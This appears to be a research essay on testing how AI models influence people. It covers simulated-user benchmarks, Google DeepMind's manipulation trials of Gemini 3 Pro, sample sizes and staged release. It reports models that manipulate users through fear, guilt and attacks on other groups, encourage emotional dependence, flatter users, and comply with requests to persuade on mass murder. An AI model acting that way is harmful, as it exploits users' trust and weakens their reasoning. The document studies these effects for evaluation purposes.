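Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe several other tests that cover fewer behaviours in more detail. INTIMA covers companionship behaviours, both those that reinforce a bond and those that maintain boundaries. Including both is useful because a model can do both in one reply, for example by saying that it is only a program and then that it will always be there. In one ImpactBench conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash said that it lacked human empathy but still called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

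HumaneBench tests whether a model still protects users' wellbeing when it is instructed not to. App makers write their own system prompts, so a model that treats people well by default may not do so in someone else's product. HumanAgencyBench tests how a model influences decisions, including whether it avoids manipulating users' values and leaves important choices to them. When ImpactBench adapted HumanAgencyBench's criteria, the ten models showed the desirable behaviours 72.7% of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 45.8% of the time.

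KORA covers risks to children. Separate tests for young users make sense because a model can behave differently depending on how old a user seems. On ImpactBench, models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 points more often with teenagers than with adults. But they were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without encouraging dependence, for example by claiming personal affection. The 20-point gap comes from a single metric and amounts to about six conversations out of 30.

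### Simulated users are too easy to please

All of ImpactBench's results depend on whether the simulated users behave like people. Reviewers found 81.4% of sampled conversations somewhat or very realistic, but a conversation can seem plausible without resembling what real users would write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. The customer-service model was the same throughout.

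For each habit, such as politeness, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

**similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)**

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a politeness similarity of 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The overall index averages six scores. Four are for behaviour, one is for how often the service model succeeded, and one is for how the customers rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

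The simulators wrote too much and gave too much information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A real customer might say they need help with a return, while a simulator would supply a full name, email address and order number. People also blamed the service model when something went wrong, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

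The service model completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers also rated it too generously. GPT-5.1, as a simulated customer, overestimated how human the service model seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, did not consistently behave more like human users. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did worse than most general-purpose models. In a small test of 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini about known differences between simulated and human users made some of its behaviour more human-like but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

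These numbers don't transfer directly to ImpactBench. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended social conversation, and their human customers were also playing a role. The bias in ImpactBench could even be in the opposite direction, because Zhou's simulated customers were too cooperative, whereas ImpactBench told its simulated users to persist and change tactics when a model resisted. Real people might give up sooner, which would make the models look worse in the test than in real use. But the test could also miss failures if real people bring a kind of distress that a simulator doesn't reproduce.

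An error in the average score matters less than an error in how models are ranked. If simulated users raised every model's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues kept the service model fixed in their main experiment, so it can't show whether simulators rank competing models wrongly. There is some evidence that they might for persuasion, since replacing one simulated listener with another changed the size of the opinion shift by more than most persuaders differed from each other.

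### Why run them anyway

The strongest argument for simulated users is that some tests would be wrong to run on people. ImpactBench checks whether a model encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, and other tests use conversations about suicide. Running these tests on real people could expose a vulnerable 13-year-old to harmful replies from an untested model. Simulated users let researchers see such replies without putting anyone at risk.

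Simulated users are also fast. If a person needed ten minutes for each conversation, testing one new model on ImpactBench's scenarios would take 809 hours of participants' time. With software, developers can repeat the test whenever they change the model and compare the new version with the old one under nearly the same conditions. Planned moves make repeated conversations more consistent. When the researchers reran conversations, the scenario objectives covered differed between runs 18.9% of the time without planned moves, compared with 6.1% with them. The judge was less consistent. It assessed the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them.

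Such a test might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released without testing for sycophancy. Simulated conversations about bad decisions could have shown that the new version agreed more than the old one, even if nobody knew how much the extra agreement would affect people.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, especially once developers can train on it. ImpactBench's metrics and transcripts are public, so outsiders can check them, but developers can also see which behaviours to remove. A model could learn to stop using pet names, for example, and still encourage attachment in ways that no metric covers.

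Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare models broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. To test social influence, the study with people would also have to measure what they believed, felt or did afterwards.

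## Trials with people before release

A trial with people can show whether a model's behaviour changes what anyone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, run by its developer, Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers counted the model's manipulative behaviour (propensity) and measured its effects on people (efficacy) in the same experiments, so they could check whether propensity predicts efficacy.

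### How Google DeepMind tested manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and arguments the person can weigh.

Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Some talked for at least five turns to a version of Gemini with hidden instructions to promote one side and to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that also had a hidden goal, but was told not to deceive anyone and was not told to manipulate. A control group read flip cards, which also favoured one side. The results therefore measure how much more a chatbot influences people than slanted reading material does, which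 is less than the chatbot's whole effect.

Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a charity. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and each study ended with a debriefing, followed by a quiz to check that participants had understood it.

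An opinion counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the side the model or cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if the person started out neutral or already on that side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The table shows odds ratios, which are the odds of each outcome divided by the odds in the control group. For example, after discussing policy with the version that had only a goal, 232 people flipped and 276 did not, compared with 174 and 379 in the control group. The odds ratio is therefore (232/276)/(174/379), or 1.83. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

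| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Opinion flipped | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
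| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

Gemini changed opinions more reliably than it changed what people did with their money. In the policy studies, about 15% of people in each Gemini group donated, compared with 12% of the control group. The difference could be due to chance.

### More manipulation without much more effect

A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. About 49% of people flipped with the manipulative version and 46% with the goal-only version, and the figures for strengthened opinions were 56% and 55%.

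A test that only counted cues would have made the manipulative version look more than three times as dangerous as the other version. Measured against the control group, it swayed only about a quarter more people, and even that difference may be noise.

Manipulation could still be harmful or effective despite this result. The margin of error on the difference in flipped opinions is about six points either way, so the instruction to manipulate could have added as much as nine points. The manipulative version was also level or ahead on all twelve outcomes in the table, and significantly ahead on three: strengthened opinions in finance and both opinion measures in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether extra cues caused those differences.

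A simple count of cues predicts so little partly because different cues went with different results. People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more when Gemini attacked another group or encouraged doubt about people and institutions around them. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common cues, so the total combines cues linked to less change with cues linked to more. These correlations don't establish cause, since Gemini may have resorted to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

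The judge model was not very reliable on difficult cases either. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57.3% of the time on a harder set labelled by other people. In a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts and lay raters agreed slightly less than they would by chance. Such mistakes would weaken any correlation between a cue and an outcome, but they can hardly explain the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

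In synthetic policy conversations with simulated users, Gemini's rates of manipulative cues were 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both were more than twice the rates with real people, though explicit instructions produced the higher rate in both settings. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher simulated rates to differences in how real and simulated participants talk. They also note that they could give the model more adversarial instructions when no person would read its replies, which may account for some of the gap.

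### Results that don't carry over

Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the version given only a goal strengthened fewer opinions than the flip cards did. Participants in the health studies rated that version less helpful than participants in the policy studies did (2.71 versus 4.25 out of 5) and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it less flexible.

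Results also differed between the control groups, where flip cards strengthened 58% of opinions in health but only 17% in finance, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews from other users. Some of Gemini's apparent success in finance may therefore be due to less persuasive flip cards.

Responses also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen their opinions but more likely to commit money or take some other step. A survey of opinions alone would have made them seem harder to influence. However, these comparisons pool all three conditions, including the flip cards, so they show that responses to the tasks differ by country, but not whether a chatbot's advantage over written arguments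 does too.

### A comparison of old and new models

Google DeepMind used a smaller version of this method to assess Gemini 3 Pro for release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK that compared the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, whether or not it had instructions to persuade. Both models were more effective than flashcards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

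Capability had risen sharply in the meantime. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. The study was too small to establish that influence stayed the same, as the comparison seems to show. The persuasion condition had 421 participants. Even with that many participants per model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more, assuming half of people show the outcome being measured. The study was better suited to its official purpose of checking whether the new model was approaching the company's threshold for severe harm.

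Other tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade, even on mass murder, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on clearly harmful topics. Yet Gemini 3 came only third of four in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment on ordinary policies. The topics and some of the models differ, so the results don't conflict. A model that always refuses to promote violence can't persuade anyone to support it, even if the model is persuasive about the minimum wage. Propensity tests are therefore most informative when they find that a behaviour never happens, because if it does happen, researchers still have to measure its effect.

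A developer could check whether counting a behaviour predicts a model's effect on people. It could take a dozen versions of a model that differ in manner, count the behaviour in each and measure each version's effect in a trial. If the effect rises steadily with the count, the count can replace a trial when the developer makes small changes. If it doesn't, the developer should stop using the count as a forecast. The developer would also need to repeat this calibration for new models. An instruction to use facts and evidence made GPT-4o more persuasive but GPT-5 less so, so a calibration based on GPT-4o would have given wrong forecasts for GPT-5.

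### A proposed set of trials

The battery proposed below combines methods that researchers have already used separately. It would compare a new model with the one it is about to replace.

| Trait | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | Change in opinion on a 0–100 scale | Share of a bonus donated to a related cause |
| Attachment | Weekly rating of sadness that the conversations are over | Unpaid time spent with the model when the tasks are finished |
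| Sycophancy | How often the model sides with both people in the same dispute | Change in how right users feel about a conflict of their own |
| Loss of variety | Similarity between different people's texts, calculated by software | Readers' judgements of how alike the texts are |

Each trait has two methods because a result that appears with only one may be a quirk of that method. Campbell and Fiske's check was meant to expose this problem. In the Indian data, for example, opinions and money gave different impressions of how much people had responded. For sycophancy, the two methods are meant to cover both propensity and efficacy.

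Participants would join one of three tracks: policy debates, personal problems or everyday writing. The personal track would measure both attachment and sycophancy. Within each track, the researchers would randomly assign people to the new model, the old model or no chatbot. The two models would have the same name and appearance and would run in the company's actual app with its usual memory and system prompt. For the policy debates, the researchers would add an instruction to argue for one side.

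The group without a chatbot would help researchers detect a gradual increase in influence. If each release were slightly more influential than the last, the difference between consecutive versions might never be large enough to cause concern. The researchers would also check whether the models' claims are accurate, because a rise in persuasive effect is less worrying if people are learning true things.

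Participants would have a short session every weekday for four weeks and answer more questions a month later. A single session would be much cheaper but could miss the effects that matter most. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a friendlier model made people more interested in future AI companionship, but a single session had no detectable effect a month later. The model's friendliness also affected whether people chose to say goodbye to it after a month, but not after one session. *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, is a possible template for a shorter test.

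Finally, the researchers would ask participants for permission to follow their use of the app for six months after the release and to send them occasional surveys. They could then check whether differences in the trial predicted differences in ordinary use. Capability benchmarks lack this evidence of predictive validity. A single release would give only one comparison between models, so the researchers would need several releases to learn how accurate the forecasts are.

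### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect:

***n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ² / δ²**

Here δ is that difference, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

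To detect a 2-point difference on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, the researchers would need 2 × 2.8² × 25²/2², or about 2,450 people per group.

Asking for people's opinions before they talk to the model reduces this number. Most of the variation in final opinions already exists at that point, and the researchers can subtract the part that the first answer predicts. If the two answers correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, that factor is 0.36, so about 880 people per group are enough.

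| Difference to detect (points) | People per group without a baseline | People per group with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 3,530 |
| 2 | 2,450 | 880 |
| 3 | 1,090 | 390 |
| 5 | 390 | 140 |

In the last persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gaps between neighbouring models ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 points. A trial with 880 people per group could easily miss such a gap, but it could still rule out a large increase in influence. If the new and old models were equally persuasive, the margin of error of about 1.4 points either way would normally exclude a 2-point rise. A company should therefore commit in advance to the largest increase it will accept and require the top of the margin of error to fall below that limit. Passing any model that shows no significant increase would reward companies for running small trials.

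Testing more traits raises the chance of a false alarm. If the researchers divided the 5% significance level equally among four traits, they would need about 1,250 people per group to detect the same 2-point difference.

Using a baseline doesn't work for attachment, because people can't say how attached they are to a model they haven't used. With the same standard deviation, 880 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 3.3 points. A trial of that size would have detected the 6-point effect of friendliness in the steering trial, but two successive commercial models may differ by less than the warm and cold versions in that trial did.

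Loss of variety is harder to detect because it is a change in the spread of people's answers or texts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people's values, warns that a sample large enough to detect a change in the average may miss a change in spread. Its groups had 50 people each. If an outcome follows a bell curve, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of variety only if the model reduces the standard deviation by about a third. With 880 people per group, a reduction of about 9% is enough.

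For written texts, the researchers could give 20 people in each group the same prompt and repeat this with 44 prompts, producing 880 texts per group. They could then compare the variety of the texts between the models 44 times, once for each prompt.

Simulated participants could help researchers plan a trial, but they could also lead them to recruit too few people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with the people in two field trials of COVID-19 vaccine promotion, in Ghana and Sweden, and found that the simulated responses varied less. Suppose a developer used simulated answers with a standard deviation of 15 to plan a trial of people whose real standard deviation was 25. If the trial had no baseline measurement, the developer would recruit about 880 people per group when it needed 2,450.

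### Cost, pay and ethics

The full battery has three tracks with three groups each. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the four-week steering trial, finishing with 880 people in each of the nine groups would require starting with about 8,700, fewer than the Google DeepMind studies had in total. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, five hours per person would cost about £520,000 in wages, before staff and recruitment fees. A company that trains leading models could afford this. The maker of a small companion app might not be able to, but a single half-hour policy trial with two groups of 880 would cost about £11,000 in wages.

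Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Four weeks of conversations and a follow-up a month later would delay a release by at least two months, in a market where the top-ranked model can change within weeks. A company could release the model after the first four weeks and include the follow-up in its later monitoring. It could also reserve the full set of tests for major releases and run shorter trials for small updates. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update was small, so even minor updates need some testing with people.

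Pay also affects what a trial can measure. People paid for every conversation keep talking to a model they might otherwise abandon, so their attendance is weak evidence that they would choose it. The unpaid period at the end of the proposed trial would help, because those who came back would be showing some interest of their own. However, a month of paid sessions might have created a habit that ordinary users wouldn't have.

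The ethical limits are harder to get around. Researchers can't have a model try to talk someone into a ruinous investment to see whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues put only small bonuses at stake, so their results may not apply to a decision about a house or an operation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, warns that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. It also says the company is looking for ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

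The proposed battery needs less deception than a manipulation study, since it mostly tests how a model behaves by default. It could still upset people, especially when the conversations end. Kirk and colleagues provided educational resources every week and at the end of the study. They also gave participants a button to report harm during any conversation, which people used only for technical problems. Participants in *Tailored to you* could have their data, including their messages, permanently deleted once they knew the study's purpose. That option seems essential for a trial in which people describe their private lives to a company's unreleased product.

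### Rare harms and staged release

A trial of this size would almost certainly miss a severe but rare harm. If a model triggered a serious mental health crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 880 participants would have about an 8% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 participants. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 crises.

The true chance of seeing a case in the trial is probably even lower, because researchers have good reason to exclude people already in crisis. A single case would also prove little, since some people have crises whatever chatbot they use. A comparison would need about 235,000 people per group to detect a rise in the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

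A popular app already has more users than any trial will recruit. In a staged release, a company first gives the new model to a small, randomly chosen share of users, perhaps 1%, while everyone else keeps the old one. For an app with 100 million users, that first group would include a million people. If nothing worrying happens, the company expands the release to 10% and then to most users, leaving a small group on the old model for a few months. Because the company chooses who gets the new model first at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence of the model's effect.

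Staged release also covers longer periods and unpaid use, which a trial can't. It would make a bad model easier to withdraw, since fewer people would have had time to grow attached to it. Companies already have some of the systems this needs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has sections on monitoring after launch and on a trusted access programme.

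In a staged release, what the company measures matters as much as how slowly it expands access. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a few users first, but measured only approval and usage. In a useful staged release, the company would repeat the trial's questions with users who agree to answer them. It would also count signs of serious harm across all users, while protecting their privacy, and set rules beforehand for when to stop. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the company should check whether people who got the new model were more or less likely to answer than those who didn't.

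Some effects would stay hidden in the early stages of a staged release. If only 1% of applicants use a new model for their cover letters, employers may not notice a loss of variety until the company has released the model widely. Staged release also does little for open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or control who uses it, so trials before release matter more.

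### Events that no trial can foresee

Even a perfect trial could not have predicted how many people would use ChatGPT, or that new rules would lead Doubao to withdraw its companions. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that forecasting a model's total influence is hopeless, because reach depends on prices, news, regulation and luck.

A trial before release cannot accurately predict a model's total influence, because that also depends on how many people will use it. Suppose a trial finds that a new model shifts opinions by 2 points more than the old one, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points, a nearly sixfold range. If the model could have anywhere from 10 million to 200 million users, its reach is uncertain by a factor of 20, and a larger trial would not reduce that uncertainty.

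A regulator or company can still use a conditional forecast. The trial estimates the effect of each conversation and how much of it lasts, and the company can combine these estimates with several assumptions about reach. If the extra influence would be acceptable with 10 million users but not with 200 million, the company knows this before the audience grows. The company also controls some of the events that expand its audience, such as making a model the default in its app or offering it for free, so it can predict the resulting large increase in users better than any outsider can.

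The objection is harder to answer if new users respond differently from the people in the trial. A model tested on adults who use it for work may later become popular with lonely teenagers, changing both its reach and its effect per conversation. No assumption about the number of users would correct for that, so the company would have to run another trial with suitable participants and safeguards. China's rules already link new safety assessments to the number of users. A similar rule could require a new trial when a different kind of user adopts a model, even if the model hasn't changed.
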